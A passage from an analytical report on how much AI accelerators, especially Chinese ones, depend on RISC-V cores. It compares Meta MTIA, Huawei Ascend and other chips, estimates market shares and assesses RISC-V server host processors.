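Meta developed MTIA mainly for the models that choose posts and advertisements on its services. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes MTIA 2i, which has 64 processing elements. Each element has two RISC-V cores, one of which has the standard vector extension with 512-bit registers, the width used in the first example above. Each also has a matrix engine and a "SIMD Engine", a fixed vector unit that is not a RISC-V core. The RISC-V cores send commands to both.

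The paper lists the peak speed of each unit, from which the shares of the total follow.

| 16-bit floating-point peak | MTIA 1 (TFLOPS) | Share | MTIA 2i (TFLOPS) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix engines | 51.2 | 94.1% | 177 | 95.5% |
| SIMD Engines | 1.6 | 2.9% | 5.5 | 3.0% |
| RISC-V vector cores | 1.6 | 2.9% | 2.8 | 1.5% |

Specifications from Meta that ServeTheHome published earlier list 5.53 TFLOPS for the MTIA 2i vector cores, twice the other source's figure. This matches 64 cores each processing 32 numbers per cycle at 1.35 GHz, with a multiply-add counted as two operations, so the two figures may differ only in the counting method. The higher figure would bring the RISC-V share to about 3 per cent.

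These cores are more useful than their peak arithmetic speed suggests. While developing the chip, Meta adopted new kinds of recommendation model, some of which handle rows of data of different lengths. The SIMD Engine's limited set of operations would have made this cumbersome, so Meta used the RISC-V vector cores. It also split normalisation and softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities, between the vector cores and the fixed units. Without the vector cores, MTIA 2i would have lost very little peak speed but might have run some of these models badly.

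In Meta's first programs, the scalar RISC-V cores could not issue commands fast enough to keep the matrix engine busy, particularly on small matrices. Tenstorrent's designers had to solve the same problem. Meta responded by adding private instructions that each start more work, and large multiplications then reached over 92 per cent of peak.

Later MTIA chips use RISC-V cores in more places. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) lists two vector cores in each element of MTIA 300, instead of one. The chip also has 16 "message engines" that exchange data with other accelerators. A RISC-V core directs each engine, while a separate circuit adds up the incoming numbers (Meta, 2026). This arrangement slows simultaneous matrix multiplication by less than 0.5 per cent, compared with more than 20 per cent on some GPUs.

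The fixed units have grown as well. According to ServeTheHome's *Meta's MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Meta packed more multipliers into the matrix engine of MTIA 400, which reaches 12,000 TFLOPS in a 4-bit format. MTIA 450, due in early 2027, will have extra hardware to relieve softmax bottlenecks. Meta seems to use programmable cores for new operations, then build dedicated circuits for those that become important enough.

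### Licensed vector cores

A company can also buy a vector core. SemiAnalysis reports that each processing element of the first MTIA contained two different RISC-V cores from Andes, a Taiwanese supplier. SiFive sells a similar product, the X280, which has the standard vector extension. Nassyr and colleagues note that the X280 has a supporting role in Blackhole.

How much of an accelerator's arithmetic a licensed core does depends on what the customer puts beside it. SiFive offers its cores for several roles. It proposes that RISC-V cores should control custom accelerators (Jon Peddie Research, *SiFive makes the case for RISC-V as the control layer*, 2026). But it also has its own version of a vector-matrix extension, and *Tiling Support in SiFive's AI/ML Software Stack for RISC-V Vector-Matrix Extension* (Nenni, 2025) describes the compiler work for it. A customer that uses this version gets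 matrix instructions without waiting for the standard extension, but depends on SiFive, whose licences the US government could restrict.

### Three grades of dependence

These designs suggest a scale for judging any accelerator that "uses RISC-V".

| Grade | What the RISC-V cores do | Example | Their share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control only | Tenstorrent's Tensix | Almost none |
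| 2 | Control and vector | MTIA 2i | 1.5 to 3% |
| 3 | All arithmetic | ET-SoC-1 | All, but mostly through private instructions |

In accelerators whose RISC-V cores only handle control, as with the Tensix baby cores, a designer who changed the instruction set would have to replace those small cores and the circuits around them, and recompile or rewrite their programs, but could keep the units that do the arithmetic. Meta made this kind of change in MTIA, replacing the single Arm core that coordinated the first generation's processing elements with four RISC-V cores in the second. This shows that such a core can be replaced between generations, though Meta chose the timing, and Coburn and colleagues do not give the cost.

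**Control and vector.** Here the designer would also have to replace the vector cores, including their registers, and change the compiler to produce different vector instructions, but could again keep the matrix engine. How much other software would have to change depends on how it was written. Meta's models are in PyTorch, a standard AI framework, and need no changes specific to MTIA. Many of the smaller programs that carry out each operation are in Triton, a language that *Triton for MTIA* (2026) says hides the differences between accelerators. These would mostly need recompiling and retuning. Programs that name RISC-V vector instructions directly, as the loop above does, would need rewriting. The designer could instead move the vector work to fixed circuits, but the chip would then be less well suited to new kinds of model.

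If a chip's RISC-V cores do all the arithmetic, replacing RISC-V would mean redesigning every computing core, recompiling every program and rewriting the fastest ones by hand. Engineers could in principle keep the multipliers, on-chip memory and network. They could also keep the company's own vector and matrix operations, which are not part of the RISC-V standard, but they would have to fit them to a different core with different registers. A grade 3 chip that used the standard vector extension would have less private hardware to carry over, but more of its software would stop working, including compilers and libraries that other people had written for that extension.

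## Which instruction sets Chinese AI accelerators use

Huawei supplies about half of Chinese-designed data-centre accelerators, and its Ascend chips don't appear to belong to any of the three grades. Their arithmetic units and the small processors that direct them run Huawei's own instruction set, while the larger processors on the chip use Arm's. Most of the Chinese companies that openly build on RISC-V make chips for cars, cameras and other devices that run AI models outside data centres. The main uncertainty is which instruction sets control the chips from T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and a group of smaller suppliers. Depending on the answer, RISC-V could direct almost none of the computing power in Chinese-designed accelerators, or about half of it.

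### How an Ascend core runs a program

A program for an Ascend core mixes instructions for calculating addresses, moving data, multiplying matrices and processing vectors. According to *Basic Architecture*, part of Huawei's programming guide, the core's scalar unit, a kind of "mini CPU", sorts these instructions.

1. The scalar unit reads the instructions in order from a small cache.
2. It executes the scalar ones itself, such as updating an address or checking whether a loop has finished.
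3. It puts every other instruction in a queue. The matrix unit (which Huawei calls the Cube), the vector unit and the data-movement engines have separate queues.
4. Each queue works through its instructions in order, but the queues run at the same time.

To multiply the two 32-by-32 tiles from the Tenstorrent example, one data-movement engine copies them from the chip's main memory into a buffer, and another copies them from there into the Cube's input buffers. The Cube multiplies them and adds up the products in an output buffer. A unit called FixPipe then sends the result back to main memory, converting its format if necessary. The Cube performs 4,096 multiply-accumulates per cycle, so it needs 8 cycles for the multiplication.

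Because the queues run in parallel, the Cube could start before its inputs have arrived. The program prevents this with two instructions. SetFlag, in the data-movement queue, sets a hardware bit to 1 when the copying finishes, and WaitFlag pauses the Cube's queue until the bit is set.

The scalar unit thus does much the same job as Tenstorrent's baby cores and has a similar weakness. Huawei warns that the unit is slow compared with a host CPU and advises programmers to avoid if/else statements where they can.

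The two designs differ in where the control instructions come from. A baby core runs ordinary RISC-V code with Tenstorrent's commands added, so Tenstorrent could start from a free compiler. On Ascend, the scalar instructions arrive in the same stream as the matrix and vector ones, and Huawei's own compiler, BiSheng, produces them all, so Huawei had to write more of the software itself. *DaVinci*, a presentation by Liao, Tu and colleagues (2019), lists three levels of compiler above the instruction set: a C-like language for experts, another for skilled programmers, and a mathematical one for novices.

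This independence may have made Huawei's software worse. xpu.pub's *Huawei's Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China's AI Void* cites a Financial Times report that users found the Ascend 910 and its successors unsatisfactory and mainly blamed the software. A private instruction set doesn't have to lead to poor software, though, since Nvidia has one too.

The matrix unit does nearly all of the arithmetic. Liao and colleagues report that each core in Huawei's original Ascend 910 can perform up to 8,192 matrix operations and 256 vector operations per cycle, so the vector unit accounts for 3 per cent of peak operations. It still takes up almost half as much chip area as the matrix unit (0.9 square millimetres compared with 1.9) because it has to handle many kinds of operation. Later cores have two vector units for each matrix unit, which raises the vector share to about 6 per cent if each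 unit is as fast as before. Meta uses RISC-V cores for part of the vector work in its MTIA chips, while Huawei still uses its own instruction set for that work.

### The Arm processors on the same chip

An Ascend chip also needs processor cores that can run an operating system, and the original 910 had 16 of them. TechInsights, a firm that analyses chips, identifies them as the Taishan cores from Huawei's Kunpeng 920 server processor, which use version 8.2 of Arm's instruction set. They could run a full operating system, so in principle the chip did not need a separate host processor, but the server in the 2019 slides combined eight 910s with two Intel Xeon processors.

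Huawei's smaller Ascend 310, for edge devices, had eight Cortex-A55 cores and one Cortex-M3 for real-time tasks. Arm designed both types of core, whereas Huawei designed its own Taishan cores and took only the instruction set from Arm.

In Huawei's current software guide, *AI CPU Programming* still describes the AI CPU as "an Arm64-based processor on the device" that runs a basic version of Linux. It handles work with many branches and no matrix multiplication, which the scalar unit is poorly suited to. Programmers put AI CPU code in a separate file. Huawei's *AI CPU Operator Compilation* shows that BiSheng compiles this file and the AI Core code separately, then links them into one program. A single Ascend program can therefore contain both Arm instructions and Huawei's own.

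The guide does not name the chips it applies to, so it does not prove that the newer 910C and 950 have Arm cores. They probably do, because the 910C descends from the 910 and Huawei would otherwise need a second version of this software.

RISC-V has been Huawei's stated alternative to Arm since 2019. After the United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist, its executive Eric Xu said that if Arm's new technologies became unavailable, "we can also use RISC-V", and that the challenge was "not insurmountable". Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Seeks Independence From the US With RISC-V and Ascend Chips* quoted Xu and reported that Huawei had not started to switch and preferred to stay with Arm. A RISC-V restriction would threaten Huawei's backup plan for its Arm-based cores more than its existing chips.

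### From the 910 to the 950

Huawei's original 910 chip, from 2019, had 32 AI Cores on one computing die. According to xpu.pub, Huawei revised the cores for the 910B, then made the 910C by putting two dies like the 910B's in one package.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) lists 24 matrix cores and 48 vector cores on each of these dies. The package's 48 matrix cores can therefore do 48 × 4,096 = 196,608 multiply-accumulates per cycle, 50 per cent more than the original 910, before any increase in clock speed. Every matrix and vector core has its own scalar unit, so one 910C contains 144 small control processors. This is comparable to the hundreds of baby cores on a Tenstorrent chip, but the 910C's control processors run Huawei's instructions.

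Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* reports that the Ascend 950 series and the planned 960 and 970 have an entirely new instruction set. The reference page *Ascend 910* describes the 950 as combining the approach of earlier Ascend chips, in which a single instruction applies to a long row of numbers, with that of Nvidia's GPUs, in which many small threads run the same program together.

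Huawei still divides the work among matrix, vector and scalar units after this change. The same page lists 36 subsystems, each with one matrix core and two vector cores, and Peddie describes a combination of matrix, vector and scalar engines in *Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processor*. Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 351x*, which appears to cover this generation, describes the same ratio of cores, and each core has a scalar unit that can load its own code. Huawei also added a direct path from the matrix unit's output buffer to the vector unit's buffer, so the result of a multiplication can go straight to an activation function.

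If Huawei can replace the instruction set of its main product between generations, it does not need an outside standard for this part of the chip. But its programmers have to recompile their software and probably rewrite the parts they tuned by hand for the old instructions.

The instruction sets of a few small controllers in Ascend chips remain unidentified. Every large chip has such controllers for jobs like starting up, managing power and scheduling tasks. The 2019 slides show a task-scheduling subsystem in the 910 but don't identify its processor, and Huawei's programming guides concentrate on the AI Core and AI CPU, which customers can program. If one of the other controllers used RISC-V, Ascend would technically contain it, as Nvidia's GPUs do, but RISC-V would not direct the arithmetic.

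### T-Head, Cambricon and the other data-centre suppliers

Evidence of this quality is lacking for the other Chinese suppliers of data-centre accelerators: T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Hygon, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX, Moore Threads, Biren and Enflame. The instruction sets of their arithmetic units and control processors are best treated as "not established" rather than "not disclosed", because some of these companies may have disclosed them in manuals or prospectuses.

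T-Head, Alibaba's chip design unit, is the most important of these cases. It sells the Zhenwu accelerators and ships more than any other Chinese supplier except Huawei. Alibaba's research academy also designs the XuanTie family of RISC-V processors, so T-Head could get control cores for Zhenwu from within the group. That would make RISC-V a convenient choice, but it doesn't show that Zhenwu uses RISC-V.

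Biren was the lawmakers' only example of an AI chip company using RISC-V. Even if they were right, Biren is too small to affect the total much. It is not named in the market figures for 2025, and all the unnamed Chinese suppliers together shipped about 9 per cent of Chinese-designed cards. Moore Threads and Enflame are not named either, so they are also too small to make much difference.

Several of these companies describe their products as GPUs. They may well use in-house instruction sets for the arithmetic, as Nvidia and AMD do, but the label doesn't indicate which instruction sets the controllers use.

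Control cores are harder to identify than arithmetic units. Tenstorrent has to document its baby cores because customers can program them, but a company whose customers program only the arithmetic units can change its controllers without telling anyone. Programming documentation may therefore be enough to tell whether a chip is grade 2 or 3, but not whether it is grade 1.

### Chinese chips that do build on RISC-V

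Stream Computing's P920 is the clearest example of a Chinese data-centre accelerator based on RISC-V. RISC-V International published a description of it in 2021. The chip is designed for inference (running trained models) and has 32 cores, called NeuralScale. Each core has a vector unit with 64 multiply-accumulate circuits and a matrix unit with 2,048 (64 × 32). The circuits accept 16-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers.

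The whole P920 chip has 65,536 matrix multipliers, half as many as the original Ascend 910, and its vector units also account for about 3 per cent of the total. It uses ordinary DDR memory rather than HBM. Both the vector and matrix units are inside what RISC-V International calls the "neural processor core". The P920 belongs in grade 3 if the matrix unit counts as part of a RISC-V core, and in grade 2 if it counts as a separate engine.

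The P920 shows that a Chinese company could design a RISC-V accelerator for data centres by 2021. It doesn't show that such chips sell well, and Stream Computing is not among the suppliers named in the market figures for 2025 or 2026. Sophgo also designs RISC-V processors, but it is unclear how much its AI accelerators rely on them.

Most of the other examples are edge chips. TMTPost's *中国RISC-V，百花齐放*, a survey of Chinese RISC-V products from June 2026, describes two that can run language models:

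- SpacemiT's K3 can run models with 30 to 80 billion parameters on the device itself. Its AI performance is 30 times that of its predecessor.
- Rockchip's RK182X is a coprocessor with several RISC-V cores, a separate neural processing unit (NPU) and 2.5 or 5 gigabytes of memory. It can run models with 3 or 7 billion parameters.

Rockchip relies mainly on Arm and uses RISC-V in a supporting role. Its RV1126, a chip for network cameras and smart door locks, has four Arm cores, a RISC-V microcontroller and an NPU that does 2 trillion operations per second. An Ascend 950 does about 1,000 trillion per second in an 8-bit format, roughly 500 times as many.

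ESWIN makes chips for consumer devices, cars and edge computing. It has designed more than 20 RISC-V cores, according to TMTPost's *国产RISC-V有了新叙事*. Its "77" chip has an in-house NPU and can run large models locally. As in the RK182X, the NPU is separate from the processor cores, so the chip could need RISC-V for control but not for matrix arithmetic.

ESWIN's chief technology officer, He Ning, has described RISC-V as established in embedded products but still entering data centres. Xu Yinchuan, whose firm invested in ESWIN, expects cloud inference to be an early opportunity for RISC-V because its workloads are fairly standard. Xu also said that some Chinese makers of RISC-V server chips had received test orders from Nvidia. Test orders are still far from mass deployment.

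The edge market explains why the totals for RISC-V are so large. TMTPost reports that China shipped more than 3 billion RISC-V chips in a year, half of the world total. The lawmakers cited the same share for 2022. By comparison, customers in China bought about 4 million data-centre accelerators in 2025, fewer than one for every 700 RISC-V chips.

The table applies the three grades to these chips. For an edge chip whose arithmetic instructions are not established, the grade is a minimum.

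| Chip or maker | Market | Arithmetic units | Control processors | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910 | Data centre | Huawei's own | Huawei's own, plus Arm | None |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Data centre | Huawei's own | Huawei's own, probably plus Arm | None |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | Data centre | Huawei's new set | Huawei's new set, probably plus Arm | None |
| T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Hygon, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX, Moore Threads, Biren, Enflame | Data centre | Not established | Not established | Open |
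| Stream Computing P920 | Data centre | RISC-V-based | RISC-V | 2 or 3 |
| Sophgo's accelerators | Not established | Not established | Not established | Open |
| SpacemiT K3 | Edge | Not established | RISC-V | At least 1 |
| Rockchip RK182X | Edge | Separate NPU, instruction set not established | RISC-V | At least 1 |
| ESWIN 77 | Edge | In-house NPU, instruction set not established | RISC-V | At least 1 |

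"None" for the Ascend chips refers to the cores that do or direct the arithmetic, and leaves aside the unidentified small controllers.

### Who supplies China's data centres

Suppliers shipped about 4 million accelerator cards in China in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). Nvidia shipped 2.2 million of them and Chinese companies 1.65 million. These are the best public figures, and they come from the market research firm IDC, whose reports Reuters has seen.

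In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 cards, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) also reports that nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers IDC tracks increased their shipments.

| Supplier | Cards in 2025 | Share of Chinese-designed cards, 2025 | Share of all cards, first half of 2026 |
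|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | | 34% |
| AMD | 160,000 | | Not listed |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 49% | 28% |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 16% | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 7% | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 7% | 4% |
| Hygon | about 83,000 | 5% | 3% |
| MetaX | about 66,000 | 4% | Not listed |
| Iluvatar CoreX | about 50,000 | 3% | Not listed |
| Other Chinese suppliers | about 140,000 | 9% | Not listed |

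The news reports give only percentages for Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX in 2025, so their card numbers are calculated, as is the figure for other Chinese suppliers. The shares listed in the 2026 column add up to 81 per cent. The remaining 19 per cent belongs to AMD, the six other Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks, and any remaining suppliers.

This remainder makes Huawei's lead among Chinese companies somewhat uncertain for 2026. Huawei's share of Chinese-designed cards was between about 43 per cent, if Chinese companies shipped all of the remainder, and 60 per cent, if they shipped none of it.

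IDC also counts GPUs separately from other accelerators. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that the others reached 1.016 million units in the first half of 2026, overtaking GPUs for the first time, and that Chinese manufacturers dominated this category. More than half of these units must have been Huawei's. The market is thus moving towards specialised designs like Ascend, but this does not show whether the other makers, like Huawei, chose private instruction sets for control.

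### How much computing power could depend on RISC-V

These shares bound how much of China's AI hardware a RISC-V restriction could affect. The relevant total is accelerators that Chinese companies design. Nvidia's cards almost certainly contain RISC-V controllers, given the programme that CSIS describes, so at least a third of the accelerators shipped in China in early 2026 had RISC-V cores. But Nvidia designed those cores in-house, and they don't make any Chinese designer dependent on RISC-V.

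The first estimates assume that every Chinese card does the same amount of computing. In 2025, the cards behind Huawei's 49 per cent share used Huawei's own instruction set. No supplier with a published market share has been shown to depend on RISC-V, and the P920's sales were too small to appear in the figures, so the lowest estimate is close to zero for every grade. The highest assumes that all the unresolved cases use RISC-V.

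| Role of RISC-V in Chinese-designed cards, 2025 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 3: does all the arithmetic | Near 0 | 51% |
| Grade 2: controls the chip and does vector work | Near 0 | 51% |
| Grade 1: only directs the arithmetic | Near 0 | 51% |
| Any RISC-V core, including start-up and power controllers | Near 0 | 100% |

The first three rows are alternatives, so their maximums can't all be true at once. The last row reaches 100 per cent because the instruction set of the small controllers in Ascend is also unidentified. Counting these controllers doubles the range, although they have the least influence on how fast a chip runs a model.

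The true shares for grades 2 and 3 are probably far below their upper limits. A share above about 9 per cent would require at least one of the six named suppliers after Huawei to do arithmetic in RISC-V cores, and such a company would have good reason to publicise it, as ESWIN does. TMTPost names 11 Chinese companies with RISC-V chips in mass production, none of which is among IDC's named accelerator suppliers, though the list is incomplete and might omit companies that use RISC-V only inside a larger product. Feldgoise also observes that AI chip designers typically use in-house instruction sets, which is consistent with the evidence on Huawei, the one large Chinese supplier for which there is good evidence. Grades 2 and 3 together probably account for less than 10 per cent of Chinese-designed computing power.

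The figure for Grade 1 is much harder to narrow down. A free instruction set suits a small control core, and both Nvidia and Meta switched to RISC-V for such cores. If T-Head alone made the same choice, the figure would be 16 per cent. If Cambricon and Kunlunxin did too, it would be 30 per cent. The market data provide no basis for choosing between these figures.

Cards are also an imperfect measure of computing power, because a large training chip and a small inference chip each count as one. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) that IDC did not specify which products made up even Nvidia's share, or whether they included the advanced B200 and B300. The 51 per cent limit changes as follows if Huawei's average card is faster or slower than the other Chinese suppliers' average card.

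| Speed of an average Huawei card, relative to other Chinese cards | Highest share of computing power for grades 1 to 3, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Half as fast | 67% |
| Equally fast | 51% |
| Twice as fast | 34% |

Huawei's cards are probably faster than average. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, expects Chinese companies to ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, up 136 per cent. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, compared with IDC's 1.65 million Chinese cards of all kinds. Unless the firms' methods differ in other ways, IDC's total includes many less powerful products. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to have more than half of the Chinese high-end total in 2026. If so, the realistic upper limit for 2025 is between a third and a half.

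The 2026 figures raise the limit again, because Huawei's share of Chinese-designed cards may have fallen to 43 per cent. If all the cards were equally fast, that would leave up to 57 per cent open. Identifying the control cores in T-Head's Zhenwu would reduce the uncertainty more than any other finding, because T-Head accounts for almost a third of the cards whose control processors have not been identified.

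## The general-purpose processors that work beside accelerators

The technical case for restricting RISC-V is stronger for the host processor than for any part of the accelerator. A host depends on a large body of existing software, most of it for x86 and Arm, and AI agents are raising demand for hosts. A restriction could hold back China's data centres if they came to depend on RISC-V hosts. So far, Chinese AI servers use x86 and Arm processors, and RISC-V server chips are only beginning to appear.

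### Why the instruction set matters more in a host

The software on a Tensix baby core fits into a few kilobytes, and Tenstorrent can recompile all of it. The host in an AI server runs the Linux kernel, drivers for the accelerators and network cards, a Python interpreter, PyTorch, databases and monitoring tools. Each of these needs a separate version for every instruction set.

Much of this software is open source, and recompiling it is often enough. Some of it takes more work, such as encryption and video libraries, which contain parts that programmers wrote in assembly for speed. A web browser's JavaScript engine generates machine code as it runs, so it needs a code generator for each instruction set. Programs with many threads can also crash on Arm or RISC-V because of hidden mistakes that were harmless on x86, which guarantees more about the order in which one core sees another's writes.

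Only the vendor can recompile closed-source software. Most vendors of commercial software support x86 first, as TMTPost notes, and customers have built their habits and maintenance systems around it. A RISC-V host can translate x86 programs while they run, but this slows them down.

Software is less of an obstacle for an AI host than for a general business server, though. An AI host mostly runs Linux and open-source programs, and a cloud company that serves its own models knows in advance nearly everything the machine will run. TMTPost accordingly counts AI inference servers among the promising markets for RISC-V and traditional enterprise servers among the difficult ones.

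### Why AI agents need more host processors

When a chatbot answers a question, the host does little more than convert the text into tokens, pass them to the accelerators and convert the answer back. An agent also calls tools. A coding agent, for example, changes a program, has the tests run on ordinary processors, reads the result and tries again.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of accelerators can generate text for 50 agents at a time. Each agent alternates between 20 seconds of generating text and 40 seconds of running tools on two processor cores. To keep the accelerators busy, the operator needs 150 agents, of which 100 are running tools at any moment. Those 100 agents occupy 200 cores, or about three 64-core processors, that a chatbot would not need.

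In 2024, CSET described a typical system as having one CPU for four or more AI chips. Arm has since told its shareholders that data centres will need more than four times their current CPU capacity per gigawatt as AI agents spread. Arm sells CPU designs and has an interest in that forecast, but demand for CPUs does appear to be rising. Intel warned Chinese customers of delivery times of up to six months for server CPUs, and AMD called the global market "tight", according to Reuters' *Nvidia begins Vera CPU sales pitch to Chinese clients* (2026).

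A shortage of host processors could in principle limit how much China gets out of its accelerators, but RISC-V wouldn't necessarily relieve the shortage. A fast RISC-V server processor needs advanced manufacturing just as an Arm or x86 one does, and a free instruction set doesn't add manufacturing capacity.

### RVA23 and the server platform

RISC-V's flexibility helps in a control core but causes problems in a host processor. Because most of the instruction set consists of optional extensions, a software publisher cannot tell which instructions a customer's processor has. A program that uses vector instructions will crash on a core without them. Some makers have also added private instructions, which are useful in an accelerator whose owner writes all the software but split the software for general-purpose processors into incompatible versions.

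RISC-V International's RVA23 profile lists the extensions that every compliant 64-bit application processor must have. They include the vector extension and support for virtual machines, which cloud companies use to divide one server among many customers. Because these extensions are mandatory, a software publisher can compile a program once for all RVA23 processors.

RVA23 covers only the processor cores. Two compliant servers could still start up differently, or report a failing memory chip in different ways, and the same copy of Linux might work on just one of them. The server platform specification 1.0, which appeared at the RISC-V Summit Europe in June 2026, deals with the rest of the machine. TMTPost lists its main requirements:

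- standard firmware for starting the operating system (UEFI and ACPI, which x86 servers also use);
- standard rules for PCIe devices, such as accelerators, and for their access to memory;
- remote management, secure start-up and the handling of hardware faults;
- several features that RVA23 leaves optional, including larger memory addresses and a hardware source of random numbers.

A specification only a few months old is meant to let one unmodified Linux image run on any brand of RISC-V server. Ubuntu 26.04, released in April 2026, was the first long-term-support release of a business operating system with native optimisation for RISC-V, according to TMTPost. The outlet concludes that businesses no longer need to adapt their software. That seems too optimistic, since the specification has had little time to be tested in working data centres, and Ubuntu's support does not make a closed-source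 database run on RISC-V.

### CUDA and NVLink Fusion

A host also needs software from the accelerator's maker. In CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, part of a program runs on the GPU and part runs on the host, which copies data and starts the GPU's work. The host part relies on Nvidia's driver and libraries, which Nvidia has to build for each instruction set. In July 2025, at a RISC-V conference in Shanghai, Nvidia announced that it would support RISC-V hosts.

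The first RISC-V servers are arriving. In August 2026, SiFive introduced BigSky, a development server with 32 of its P870 cores and 256 gigabytes of memory (Lilly, 2026, *SiFive Drives RISC-V Into The Data Center With BigSky Server Platform*). Cloud companies and software vendors can use it to port and tune their programs, according to Li (2026) in *SiFive BigSky brings RISC-V into data centers with CUDA, Nvidia links*.

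SiFive and Nvidia also plan to connect RISC-V processors directly to Nvidia GPUs through NVLink Fusion, which opens Nvidia's fast links to other companies' chips. The links would carry data faster and with less delay than PCIe. The difference matters when the host processor stores part of a model's working data in its own memory and the GPU keeps fetching it, but matters little when the host only passes a question to the GPU. TMTPost regards the plan as RISC-V's entry into the core of the AI data centre, but says that operating-system support, cluster scheduling and large-scale commercial testing are unfinished.

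China would benefit from this work mainly through the open-source programs that engineers port and tune on BigSky, which should also run on a Chinese RVA23 processor. CUDA and NVLink serve Nvidia's GPUs, while an Ascend or Zhenwu accelerator needs a driver from Huawei or T-Head. A US restriction on joint work might slow improvements to the open-source programs, but it could hardly stop Chinese companies from downloading what others publish.

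### How fast Chinese RISC-V processors are

Alibaba's XuanTie C950 is the fastest Chinese RISC-V core with a published score. The company's research academy unveiled it on 24 March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Chip Design to Meet Surging Demand for AI* (2026). It is a design that chipmakers can build into their own processors, in clusters of up to eight cores. CNX Software's *Alibaba XuanTie C950* (2026) lists support for RVA23, a matrix coprocessor and the standard vector extension. The coprocessor uses Alibaba's own version of the unfinished attached matrix extension, so programs written for it may not run on other companies' chips.

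Alibaba reports a score of about 70 at 3.2 GHz on SPECint2006, a set of ordinary integer programs that measures one core at a time. That is three times the score of its earlier C920. Published comparisons with other processors disagree:

- Sharwood (2026), in *Alibaba delivers RISC-V server chip optimized to run China's top AI models*, cites an analysis by the Google researcher Laurie Kirk that puts the C950 almost level with Apple's M1, a laptop chip from 2020.
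- TMTPost compares it with Arm's Cortex-A76, a phone core from 2018.

The M1 comparison is more plausible. Dividing the score by the clock speed gives about 22 points per GHz. The Chinese industry treats 15 points per GHz as the minimum for high-performance computing, a level it bases on x86 and Arm processors, according to Huxiu's *英伟达Vera CPU即将进入中国客户下单系统，中国RISC-V高性能计算迎战* (2026). A phone core from 2018 probably wouldn't exceed that minimum by almost half.

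Neither comparison is with a current server core. Makers of Arm and x86 server processors now generally use the 2017 version of the benchmark, and scores from the two versions can't be compared directly. If the M1 comparison is right, the C950 was more than five years behind Apple when Alibaba announced it. The C950 is probably still fast enough to supply accelerators with data and run an agent's tools, but the operator would need more cores, or have to wait longer, than with the best Western chips.

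Other Chinese companies are close behind. Huxiu counts more than ten in mainland China that are attempting RISC-V server chips, and at least five with cores that score above 15 points per GHz. An open-source Chinese core has reached 14.78 points per GHz. One company has delivered a 40-core server processor without private instructions, so that standard software will keep working on it. In October 2026, SpacemiT announced the Vital Stone V100, which has 46 RISC-V cores running at up to 2.4 GHz and can work in pairs, according to ServerNews' *46 ядер RISC-V и 8 каналов DDR5* (2026).

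Huxiu also reports that Chinese RISC-V processors reached 90 per cent of the speed of x86 processors of the same generation in video coding, and 1.88 times their speed in encryption. Special instructions can speed up encryption enormously, so we can infer little from the encryption result about how such a processor would run a database or a Python program.

Manufacturing may hold the C950 back more than its design does. According to TrendForce's *Alibaba Unveils RISC-V XuanTie C950 CPU for AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba verified it on a 5-nanometre process but did not name the manufacturer, which Nikkei's sources thought might be TSMC. Analysts quoted in the article expected that limited capacity would prevent Alibaba from producing the C950 in large numbers.

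### What Chinese AI servers use today

Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the host processors in Chinese AI servers, but sales and product news from 2026 gives a reasonably clear picture.

| Processor | Instruction set | Position in China |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD server CPUs | x86 | Customers signing long-term purchase deals |
| Huawei Kunpeng | Arm | Host in Huawei's own AI systems |
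| Hygon C86 | x86 | New model with up to 128 cores |
| Loongson 3C3000 | LoongArch, its own | 16 cores, for cheap small-business servers |
| Nvidia Vera | Arm | Offered to customers from June 2026 |
| XuanTie C950, SpacemiT V100 | RISC-V | Announced in March and October 2026 |

Chinese customers still accept poor terms to get American processors. *Intel and AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese customers* (James, 2026) relays a report that these customers had agreed to buy guaranteed volumes for about a year, without a fixed price, after prices rose by more than 40 per cent. Some of the deals run for two years or longer.

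Huawei can supply its own host processors. Its CloudMatrix384 system contains 384 Ascend 910C accelerators and 192 Kunpeng processors, according to the 2025 paper that describes it. Huawei's 2019 server used Intel Xeons instead. The company therefore moved from x86 (Xeon) to Arm (Kunpeng) host processors while keeping the same family of accelerators, which suggests that a Chinese accelerator is not tied to its host's instruction set.

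Hygon offers another domestic option that runs x86 software. *Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that Hygon's newest core does 15 per cent more work per clock cycle. Loongson's latest server processor is much smaller. *China's Loongson launches homegrown 16-core server CPU built on LoongArch architecture* (Uko, 2026) reports that it draws 40 watts and is meant for file, database and web servers. The processor is therefore an unlikely host for a large AI system.

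RISC-V's share of these hosts is probably close to zero. The platform specification dates only from June 2026, and the chips in the table's last row are newer than most of the servers in use. According to TMTPost, RISC-V was previously used in AI servers as an auxiliary controller, outside the main computing path.

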